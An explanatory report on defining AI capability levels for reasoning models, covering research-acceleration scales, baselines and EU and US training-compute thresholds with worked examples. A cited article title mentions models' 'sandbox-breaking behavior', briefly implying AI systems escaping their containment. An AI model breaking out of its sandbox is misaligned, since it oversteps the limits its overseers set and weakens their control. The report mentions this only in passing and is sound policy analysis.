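# Whether AI capability levels can be well defined for reasoning models

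## What a capability level is and how a reasoning model is made

A capability level is a named point on a scale of what an AI system can do. Examples could include being able to help a novice make a weapon or to double the speed of AI research. AI companies promise stronger precautions once their models reach certain levels, lawmakers impose legal duties based on them, and forecasters predict when models will reach them. A threshold is a level at which a rule or commitment takes effect, or a stand-in for such a level, such as the amount of computing used to make a model.

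In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in a stock-market filing that it had met its own threshold for research speed. In a system card (a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests) dated one day earlier, it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go.

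The hard cases now mostly concern reasoning models, which are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers often use earlier AI systems to help make them, their training has many stages, and their capabilities depend on the computing power and tools they have when they run.

### Six kinds of level

Capability levels differ first in the quantity that defines them. The first three rows of the table only illustrate the form a definition can take. The other three paraphrase an essay on reasoning models by Epoch AI, a research institute, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

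| What defines the level | Example |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations |
| Test scores | The model solves at least half of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks |
| Length of task | The model completes, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours |
| Comparison with human experts | Given an arbitrary mathematical statement, the AI finds a correct proof or disproof within 30 days more reliably than any individual mathematician could (Epoch AI) |
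| Speed-up of research | AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they would in two at baseline, plausibly in large part because of automated research (Anthropic) |
| Danger | The AI can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential (Anthropic) |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. The developer can calculate it without running any tests, which makes it useful to lawmakers, but it measures an input and is a poor guide to any particular ability. Test scores measure ability more directly, but a single benchmark covers only a narrow range of tasks, so some scales combine many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, is a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks. Levels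 based on task length use a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Anthropic also has a level that compares AI with experts. Its models would reach this level if they could fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The doubled speed in the table is another way to reach the same level.

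"Speed-up of research" can mean labor acceleration or a faster pace of progress. Labor acceleration is how many times faster a company's staff would have to work to match the benefit of AI assistance. Pace of progress is how fast the company's models improve, whatever the cause. Anthropic defines its level by pace of progress and warns in a footnote that doubling researchers' productivity is different, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

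Danger levels also depend on the user and the rest of the world. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon (a level it calls CB-1). It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare expert talent needed to make a novel one (CB-2). Roughly, levels further down the table are closer to what people worry about but harder to measure directly.

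### How a developer makes a reasoning model

Two reasoning models illustrate the stages. DeepSeek-R1 is an early one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Epoch AI summarised its training when it was new. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, describes a current model of the same name.

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage. The model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For MAI-Thinking-1, the main run covered 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news. Text written by earlier AI models can enter the training data at this stage, because developers can add it on purpose and because the web is full of it. Microsoft chose not to use text generated by language models, but it could only try to avoid and remove the machine-written pages already in its sources.

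Microsoft AI then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with more weight on science, mathematics and code, in a stage it calls mid-training. It describes this stage in the chapter on pre-training, although the stage follows the main run, so the names of the stages are partly a matter of choice. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that has not yet learned how to behave towards a user, how to carry a long task through, or how much to think before answering.

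Post-training covers the later stages that supply these things. In fine-tuning on examples, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate them. People or an earlier model can write the examples, and reasoning models are unusually good at it. When a reasoning model reaches an answer that is confirmed to be correct, its reasoning trace (the text it produced on the way) can serve as a worked example. Epoch AI noted that such traces can improve ordinary language models as well as later reasoning models. It suspected that this had already happened with Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, because the version without reasoning did well on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. That score is not proof of how xAI trained the model. Microsoft skipped this step for MAI-Thinking-1, which had seen no reasoning traces when it began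 learning to reason.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is the training stage that turns a base model into a reasoning model. The model attempts a problem, a program compares the answer with the correct one or runs the code against tests, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. When DeepSeek trained R1, it rewarded only the correct final answer, not sensible intermediate steps. R1 still learned to write long chains of reasoning, and the longer chains gave better results. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on this stage, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model.

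Microsoft ran its reinforcement learning for thousands of steps and trained three specialist models: one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then combined their abilities into a single model. Each specialist could have been tested for its own capability level, but an assessor who looks only at the released model never sees them.

Checkable rewards require an easy way to check answers. A proof assistant (a program that verifies formal proofs) can provide one in mathematics, and so can automatic tests in programming. No comparable check exists for a legal brief, but a developer can have another language model grade the answers. Epoch AI counted a task as easy to verify if a model could reliably judge the quality of the work. Grading gives an earlier AI a more consequential role than supplying text, because the new model learns whatever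 the grader rewards, including the grader's mistakes.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of an earlier one, called the teacher. In self-distillation, the outputs come from the model itself or an earlier version of it. Microsoft used self-distillation but avoided distilling other companies' models, arguing that imitated intelligence is quicker to acquire but harder to steer and less robust. A developer that trains its models differently might well dispute that reasoning. Some developers may also distil without asking, in which case the teacher's developer has contributed to a model it has never seen. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint about "illicit distillation", in which somebody trains another model on Claude's outputs.

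Inference is the running of a trained model on a task, and inference compute is the computing this uses. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance the model is capable of. Asking a model such as the original GPT-4 to think for longer brought sharply diminishing returns, according to Epoch AI, and reinforcement learning made the extra computing worthwhile. A score therefore reflects both the model and how it is run. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, just above the illustrative level in the table, and a different harness could plausibly push it below that level.

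Other models can also be used at this stage. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 to the general public as Fable 5.2, with stricter safeguards. Help Net Security reports that when these safeguards block a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and that Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests.

A list of training stages leaves out some of the help that earlier models give, because staff also use them to write code and run experiments. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an Indian Express article about an investigation by the nonprofit evaluator METR, attributes much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to researchers using AI as an assistant. The researchers used internal models that the company had not released.

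### What "well defined" means

In the rest of this report, a capability level is well defined if two competent assessors with the same evidence agree on whether a system has reached it.

The condition about evidence matters because people often disagree for reasons unrelated to the definition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from public documents that Anthropic had already crossed its research-speed threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on private data and found it merely plausible that the company had done so by July. These conclusions rest on different evidence and concern different dates, so comparing them doesn't test the definition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more informative because it describes researchers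 on both sides looking at the same confidential evidence. It reports that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that the researchers were significantly uncertain about it.

Two assessors can reliably agree on a capability level only if its definition specifies five things: the object they judge, the baseline, the resources, the scale, and the decision rule. This list is the report's own, and no company or standards body has set it out.

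A capability level can describe a bare model, a model with its safeguards, a model inside a harness, or a whole company. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the two products could get different results on a test of how much they help with dangerous biology. Some scores don't describe any single model. Each point on the curves in Microsoft AI's charts of MAI-Thinking-1's progress in mathematics and coding is the average score of three neighbouring checkpoints (versions saved during training).

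An assessor measures an AI's effect against a baseline, which is the situation without the AI. "Without the AI" can mean several things, even within one document. For help with novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. For research speed, it uses two baselines. Progress has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations.

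Resources include time, money, inference compute, tools and human helpers. For the mathematical level in the table, Epoch AI set a time limit of 30 days, which many such definitions lack, but it set no limit on compute, so an AI that needs a whole data center for each theorem would qualify.

What it means to double a rate of progress depends on the scale used to measure it. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. A reader who counted in plain multiples would have expected 2 × 9 = 18. Both are natural readings of "double", but the first result is more than four times the second.

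The decision rule sets how much evidence is enough and how sure the assessor must be. Anthropic's research threshold requires the company to "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can suffice. Its rule for danger levels is looser. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new model's biology results and agreed that it fell short of CB-2, but complained that readers need to know what higher number would have changed the verdict. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will be decisive, and that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

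A level can fail the two-assessor test because of any of three faults, each with a different remedy. The simplest is an unstated setting, such as the missing limit on computing in the mathematical level. Stating the limit resolves the disagreement.

An assessor who knows exactly which model, users and tools are at issue may still be unable to say whether the model "significantly" helps people with a basic technical background. Some cases are clear either way, but the word is too vague to settle the ones in between. Anthropic reduces the vagueness a little by giving an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. A convention, such as requiring a doubled success rate in a controlled trial, could remove it entirely, but cases near the line would be classified somewhat arbitrarily.

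The worst fault is a comparison that has no definite answer. Suppose the mathematical level now includes the limit on computing. The AI must still beat every human mathematician in average accuracy on "arbitrary" statements, but the average depends on which statements are sampled, and mathematics has no natural sample. If an AI outdid everybody in algebra but trailed the specialists in geometry, its rank would depend on how many statements of each kind were included. An assessor could specify a sample and get a clear result, but only for that sample. A second assessor with an equally reasonable sample could get the opposite result without either making a mistake.

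## Levels defined by how much AI speeds up research, and the problem of the baseline

A level based on research speed doesn't require picking a sample of test problems, because an AI company's work supplies the tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, set out such a scale in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (R&D is research and development). By his definition, an AI accelerates labor Y times if it helps an AI company make more powerful AIs as much as having the company's employees run Y times faster would. He calls an AI that accelerates labor 3 times a "3x AI".

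In this definition, the baseline is a company whose staff have only the AI systems publicly available in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. The company with the newer AI may spend as much on inference compute for AI assistance as on salaries. It also gets a reasonable period, such as six months, to adapt its work to the AI and use it widely. Greenblatt holds fine-tuning and elicitation fixed during that time, so the assessor is still judging the same model at the end. He excludes hardware research for simplicity.

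These conditions cover the baseline, the resources and the scale, but they leave gaps. They don't specify which AI company to use, and the salary rule lets a company that pays its staff twice as much buy twice as much inference compute, so the same model could have a higher multiple there. Greenblatt doesn't say how to decide uncertain cases. A developer that replaces its models every few months never observes a model after six months of integration, so it would have to estimate what the effect would have been.

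### Greenblatt's four levels

Greenblatt named four levels and made rough guesses about each of them.

| Level | What the AI would seem like | Speed of overall AI progress | Length of task it could handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | A junior engineer from the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires, but much faster, more persistent and more knowledgeable | About 1.6x | 4 hours |
| 10x AI | A median engineer at a top AI company, with the same advantages | About 3.2x | 2 days |
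| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TEDAI) | A top human expert, with other advantages that let it win in virtually every field | Very unclear; he had seen estimates of roughly 15x | More than a year |
| Very generally superhuman AI | Far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks | No estimate | No estimate |

He thought that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time, was plausibly at or close to 3x. That guess now looks high. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research later expected AI to speed up research engineering at leading companies by perhaps 2x by early 2027. One would expect AI to help most with engineering, so either the guess about o3 was wrong or the two measures differ a lot.

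TEDAI needed the most revision. Greenblatt wanted it to mark the point at which human cognitive labor is totally obsolete. He first required the AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks that people can do remotely, while being at least twice as fast and costing no more than half as much. He then realized that even an extremely capable AI might not meet the cost condition, because once AIs outdid the experts, wages would eventually fall and the price of computing would rise until employers hardly cared which they hired. In his revised post, he instead requires the AI's cost to be within a factor of five of the human's. A commenter objected that human labor isn't obsolete if people can still do some tasks at a fifth of the price.

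The revised version also allows the human experts to use only AI from January 2023. Without that restriction, an expert who passed every question to the AI they were being compared with would tie with it.

Job-specific knowledge caused more trouble. Some engineers in the computing hardware supply chain know their own operation in great detail, and a commenter suggested that an AI might be able to take over such a job after a month of learning from them, but not on its first day. Under a strict reading of the definition, a few jobs like this could delay TEDAI until long after AIs had overtaken people at everything important. Greenblatt replied that he now sets aside narrow experience specific to a job, and agreed that his original definition hadn't made this clear. The definition left out how long the AI may spend learning the job, and adding that would mostly fix the problem.

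He also wished he had included a level for AI that can fully automate AI R&D. That level would probably come before TEDAI, since an AI could do all of that research while still being worse than people at vision, for example.

### Why faster labor is not equally faster progress

Staff who think five times faster still have to wait for experiments, and experiments need computing. Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A simple one for AI research is:

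progress = L^0.5 × C^0.5

Here L is labor, C is the compute available for research, and both start at 1. If labor rises to 5 and compute stays the same, progress rises to 5^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 2.2. To make progress five times faster with labor alone, the company would need 25 times the labor.

The exponents of 0.5 are an assumption. They imply that a company that spent its money efficiently would divide it equally between labor and compute. If compute's share kept rising, equal exponents would become more doubtful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking capital's share of spending on AI R&D, which could help to check the assumption.

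The formula's square-root form is also an assumption. Suppose a job takes ten hours, half spent writing code and half waiting for a training run. If staff write code ten times faster, the job takes 5.5 hours, a speedup of about 1.8x, and no further increase in coding speed can raise that above 2x. The square-root formula gives 3.2x for the same tenfold acceleration.

Greenblatt's own estimates come from a different calculation. He assumed that two-fifths of AI progress comes from software and the rest from more computing, and that scarce compute removes about a quarter of the gain from a 3x AI. Without that loss, software would advance three times as fast as before, a gain of 2 times the old rate. Losing a quarter of that gain leaves 1.5, so software advances 2.5 times as fast and overall progress is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 = 1.6 times as fast. Overall progress would be 1.8 times as fast with no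 bottleneck and 1.4 times as fast if scarce compute removed half the gain.

His figure of 3.2x for a 10x AI implies that the bottleneck removes about 39% of the gain, which fits his view that compute becomes a bigger obstacle with each doubling of labor acceleration. But he also called the square root of the labor multiplier a reasonable starting guess. Applying that to software gives 0.4 × 1.7 + 0.6, or only about 1.3x overall for the 3x AI.

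Two people could therefore agree completely about how much an AI helps the staff and still disagree about how much it speeds up progress. This is Greenblatt's main reason for preferring labor acceleration. He wanted levels for discussing misalignment, the risk that AIs pursue aims their developers did not intend, so he preferred a measure that depends as little as possible on the supply of compute. This makes his scale less useful for predicting how soon the next, more dangerous model will arrive.

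He had other reasons for rejecting t-AGI, a scale that labels an AI by the length of task it can handle. He doubted that length was the key variable, and he didn't know how anyone would measure it even in principle. METR's time horizons have since weakened the objection about measurement, but his doubt about length has held up better. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, where SWE stands for software engineering, Redwood Research argued that AI benefits when a task is easy to check, because companies can more easily train models on such tasks and a model can keep working on them and correct its own mistakes. A single task length would then hide a large difference between an AI's ability on work that is easy to check and its ability on other work.

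Anthropic's old scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL) had a more basic problem, since the company had not defined any level above ASL-3 when Greenblatt wrote. It intended to define the higher levels by the precautions they would require, and he had seen people misunderstand each other as a result. He also expected people to disagree radically about descriptions of how smart an AI seems, including his own. For example, one commenter thought o3 was plausibly as smart as a 60th-percentile junior hire at Google, while Greenblatt had compared a 3x AI to one in the bottom quarter.

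### When earlier AIs help to train the model

Labor acceleration is easiest to picture when AI is an assistant that saves employees time. A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that developers of reasoning models also use earlier AIs to generate training data and grade answers. If a company couldn't use earlier AIs in this way, but its employees' brains ran at twice the speed, could it make an equally capable reasoning model on the same budget?

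The commenter was unsure, but thought it plausible that the current kind of reasoning training wouldn't work at all. The company would then need another method, which might be so much worse that the doubled speed wouldn't make up for it. In that case GPT-4.1, or whichever model helped train the first reasoning model, may already have been more than a 2x AI. This is far from what Greenblatt had in mind, and the commenter concluded that the definition probably needed changing.

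A hypothetical company uses a modest older model to write worked examples and grade practice answers, and finishes a new reasoning model in 12 months. Without the older model, the same staff would need 40 months to build an equally capable one. Since 40 divided by 12 is about 3.3, the older model seems to be a 3.3x AI, although no employee works any faster.

The figure of 3.3x also assumes that staff time accounts for all 40 months. Greenblatt's definition depends on how much faster the staff would have to work to make up for the missing AI. If the square-root formula applies, they would have to work about 11 times faster (3.3 squared). But if 15 of the 40 months are spent waiting for training runs, even infinitely fast staff would need 15 months rather than 12. The older model then has no multiple, and a more careful measurement would not produce one.

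How realistic is a gap as large as 12 months against 40? Losing reasoning training would certainly make models less capable. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The newer model did far better on difficult science and mathematics questions without needing a lot more training compute.

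Each reasoning model may also contribute to the next. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted a comment in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data for the next one, once the developer has cut the dead ends out of its successful attempts. Willison also reposted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's description of a "staircase of improvement", in which one model helps to produce the training data for another. These remarks explain why developers would want such help, but they don't show that training would fail without it.

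The training of DeepSeek-R1 and MAI-Thinking-1 suggests that it often wouldn't, since a program can check answers in mathematics and programming without an older AI. So the claim that the method wouldn't work at all looks too strong for those fields. It is more plausible for tasks like writing legal briefs, where an AI grader may be the only affordable way to check millions of answers.

The January 2023 baseline also weakens the objection a little, because the company could still use the public models of that date as graders, though poor ones. If these graders shortened the 40 months to 30, the older model's multiple would fall from 3.3x to 2.5x. But taken literally, the baseline would prevent the company from training any modern reasoning model, however fast its staff were. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it generates its own training data, and a ban on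 all AI newer than January 2023 would rule this out.

### Counting only the work that people would do

Greenblatt replied that he had meant to count only AI's help with work that employees "might do or would typically do". He noted that using AIs to generate data includes reinforcement learning, and he didn't want to count every version of that. He admitted that this limit makes the definition less precise.

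For the invented company, the limit can remove the strange result, but it doesn't produce a single number. Suppose the staff would otherwise have spent six months writing the worked examples themselves. If only that work counts, the assessor compares 18 months with 12, and the older model is a 1.5x AI.

The grading is harder to classify. If the older model graded 50 million answers and a person would need a minute for each, one full-time employee would need more than 400 years to do the same work. Employees might do this kind of work, but a company wouldn't typically ask them to do so much of it. It would grade a small sample or choose a different training method. An assessor who relies on "might do" can count the grading and get 3.3x again, while one who relies on "would typically do" would leave it out and get 1.5x.

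A standard list of tasks would reduce this disagreement. Epoch AI proposed one in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, whose title refers to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The list could include categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next", and companies could survey researchers about each category or sort their records of AI use by category. The list would need a date, because the work that people typically do changes once AI takes over part of it. For example, after a few years of automatic grading, a company may have nobody who would do the grading without AI. A list from January 2023 would match Greenblatt's baseline but leave out any tasks that reasoning models have created since.

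### Counting only engineering

Greenblatt also offered a narrower definition based on research engineering, which includes writing and running the code for experiments. An AI reaches a given multiple if using it for this work is as useful as making research engineers that many times more productive. He thought this definition would be more straightforward in the short term but less meaningful later.

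A company could in principle measure engineering acceleration with an uplift trial, which allows AI help on a random selection of tasks and compares the results with those on the rest. At the invented company, engineers use the older model only for training data and grading, so their own tasks take just as long with it as without it. The measured acceleration is therefore 1x, and two assessors with the same data should agree on it.

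The trial needs to use real work. Chan and colleagues warn that AI capability benchmarks, which make up most of the existing data, may not reflect automation in practice. An average across all engineers could also mislead, because a few people may be responsible for much of the progress, and a large benefit to them would barely show in the average.

The commenter saw a more serious gap in that an AI might be only moderately good at the tasks people typically do but extremely good at mass-producing environments for reinforcement learning. An environment is a setting in which a model can practise a task and receive a score, such as a copy of a software project with a bug to fix and tests to run. If large numbers of new environments were useful enough, this AI could cause a rapid increase in capabilities while scoring below 2x on the engineering measure.

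Suppose the invented company later acquires such an AI. Its engineers finish a ten-hour task in eight hours, but the supply of environments is so good that the next model takes six months instead of twelve. The engineering measure gives 1.25x, although the pace of progress has doubled. Greenblatt's broader definition may not count this speedup either, because employees do build some environments but would never build so many.

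Environments matter enough in practice to make the case worth considering. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), where RL means reinforcement learning, Greenblatt estimated that better environments had driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He was sceptical that further improvements would produce a jump above the existing trend, since the trend already includes steady improvement of this kind. The discussion of that post includes the expectation that AI's help in building environments would have a "probably substantial" effect, but also the view that largely automatic collection of software tools for models to practise on "doesn't unlock massive value". The doubling at the invented company is much larger than anything this evidence supports. The commenter also thought such a case unlikely in the short term, and accepted the imprecise definition as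 reasonable for now.

### Combining labor and progress

The exchange ended with a suggested rule that combined two criteria. A level would count as reached if AI doubled the speed of the labor that people would otherwise or typically do, or if overall AI progress became more than 1.5 times as fast because of the use of AI "or maybe just for whatever reason".

Under the test of overall progress, the AI that mass-produces environments now qualifies because it doubles the pace of progress. But if the assessor asks how much of the progress is due to AI, the older model that only wrote examples and graded answers also qualifies, because without it the company would have needed 40 months instead of 12. Greenblatt had excluded that older model by limiting the kinds of labor that count.

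Ignoring the cause gives more sensible answers here, because the assessor can then compare the company with its own recent past. If the model before the 12-month one took 14 months and was an equally large step forward, progress became only about 1.2 times as fast, so the older AI doesn't qualify. The newer AI qualifies because the rate of progress doubles when the time falls from 12 months to six. Anthropic's rule about doubling the rate of progress needs a similar baseline.

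A company could also pass this test without any help from AI. By the square-root formula, 2.25 times as much compute makes progress 1.5 times as fast, even if the staff work as before. Using recent history as the baseline can also hide AI's contribution. If the company had already used AI graders for the 14-month model, the baseline would include their benefit, and the comparison would measure only what had changed since.

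The newsletter Planned Obsolescence defines full automation of AI R&D by removing the staff, rather than the AI, from the comparison. The leading company has reached this level if firing all its technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. For the invented company, that means finishing a 12-month project in less than 16 months without them. The older grading model clearly fails this test because it cannot run the project, and the assessor doesn't have to work out how the company would have trained a reasoning model without the grading model. But the test identifies only the far end of the scale. It could not distinguish a company with a 2x AI from one with a 3x AI if both came to a halt without their staff, as they might.

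## Levels defined by training compute when training has many stages

A measure of research speed usually depends on what a company would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe. Training compute needs no such comparison, and a developer that has planned its model's size and training data can calculate it in advance, before the model's abilities can be tested. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission therefore asks providers (the companies legally responsible for a model) to estimate the total before pre-training starts. A provider that expects to cross the legal threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission.

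The guidelines also call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and assessors can disagree about the count itself.

### The legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators presume that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The threshold is unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

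The capability level that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is meant to capture isn't fixed, because the most advanced models keep improving. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first publicly known model to reach the threshold. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had counted 33 such models from 12 developers by June 2025. The same presumption applied to all 33, although some must have been well behind the most advanced models.

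California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same number. Both states also have a revenue test of $500 million a year. In California, a developer above that figure is a "large frontier developer" with additional duties. Rijo takes these details from a policy group and a law firm and doesn't discuss how either state treats synthetic data or distillation.

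### What a developer has to count

The EU's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines apply this rule to particular cases.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold? |
|---|---|
| Any training that changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer throws away | Yes |
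| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations, and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

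These rules date from 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists guidelines on the same subject dated 18 July 2026. That date may be an error, or the guidelines may be a new edition.

A worked example with invented numbers shows why the later stages matter. A developer trains a model with 10¹¹ active parameters (the parameters that the model uses for each token) on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Two of these produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. Pre-training therefore takes:

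6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

In reinforcement learning, the model then writes 5 × 10¹² tokens while attempting problems. Writing them takes only the first two operations, so this adds 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on the attempts takes all six operations and adds 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The model's pre-training compute is below the EU threshold, but the later training stages bring the total above it. The Commission's rules count those stages, so the provider must notify the Commission. The total is still far below the American thresholds, at about an eighth of 10²⁶ operations.

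The rule about discarded samples can also determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the developer trains on only the best tenth of the attempts. Training on them now takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but generating all of the attempts still takes 10²⁴, for a total of 1.03 × 10²⁵. If the developer could leave out the discarded attempts, the total would be 9.4 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

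Real developers may spend a much larger share of their compute on the later stages. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. A rule that counted only pre-training compute would have missed about half the total.

Compute estimates remain uncertain even when everyone agrees on what to include. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a provider that reports 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have used as little as 9.1 × 10²⁴. Two competent estimates of the same model could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but only if the model is near it.

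The guidelines are less clear about AI graders. They exclude the compute used to train a reward model, but don't mention the compute used to run one. The general rule suggests that running it counts, since the grades contribute to the new model's capabilities. If a grader as large as the invented model read every attempt once, it would add another 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission could settle this by addressing it in its list.

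### Who bears the compute of a teacher model

Compute is harder to count fairly when distillation is involved. Suppose a company has spent 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a teacher with 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters. It then pre-trains a student with 2 × 10¹⁰ active parameters on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher generates 2 × 10¹² tokens of worked answers, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the student on them takes another 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

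Under the EU rules the student's total is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. This total could change without any change in what the student learned. It would be 5.4 × 10²⁵ if the teacher's training counted as well. It would fall to about 2 × 10²⁴ if the company published the worked answers, because the compute used to write them would no longer count.

The teacher's training is left out for a good reason. One teacher can have hundreds of students, and if its full 5 × 10²⁵ were counted toward each of them, even a tiny model trained on a few of the teacher's answers would be over the threshold. But the student may inherit much of the capability that made the teacher worth regulating. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) identifies this as a separate way for capable models to stay below the threshold, and suggests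 that developers disclose where a model came from.

The method of transfer also affects the count. If the company made its small model by removing parameters from the large one, the 5 × 10²⁵ would presumably count, because the small model would start from the teacher's parameters. A developer that trains three specialist models, as Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1, must count the compute used to train all three if it merges their parameters, but may leave it out if it distils them into one model instead.

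Another passage in the guidelines complicates this, because the European Commission treats everything a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as the same model. If a company distills a student from its own model, the student could count as a later version of its teacher, with the same legal duties whatever its own compute total. It could also count as a new model, because it had its own pre-training run. The Commission itself gives distillation as one reason it is hard to say where a model begins and ends, so competent lawyers could well disagree about which reading is right.

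Compute is also hard to count in practice when a developer trains its model on answers from another company's model. The developer should include the compute used to generate the private answers it bought or took, but it may not know how large the other model is, so it can only guess.

### When another company modifies the model

The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the original model is in the systemic-risk class.

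Suppose the invented model's developer stops after pre-training and a second company carries out the reinforcement learning. The second company uses 4 × 10²⁴, of which only 3 × 10²⁴ directly changes the parameters. The guidelines use the fuller count to decide whether a model poses systemic risk and the narrower one for models that don't. Under the narrower count, the second company has used exactly a third of the 9 × 10²⁴ used in pre-training, which isn't enough to make it a provider, although the finished model is above 10²⁵.

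A smaller modification can also matter a great deal. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that fine-tuning has materially changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1, which used little compute compared with typical pre-training, also supports this. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the one-third criterion at present and calls it primarily forward-looking.

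### How far compute and capability have come apart

Even a perfect count of training compute would be a poor guide to ability if models with the same compute differed widely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that reasoning models achieved a tenfold "compute-equivalent gain" on some science and mathematics benchmarks, meaning that a similar model without reasoning training would have needed ten times the training compute to match them. In the worked example, reinforcement learning raised the total compute by less than half. If it brought the same tenfold gain, the finished model would perform on such tests like a model without reasoning training that used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

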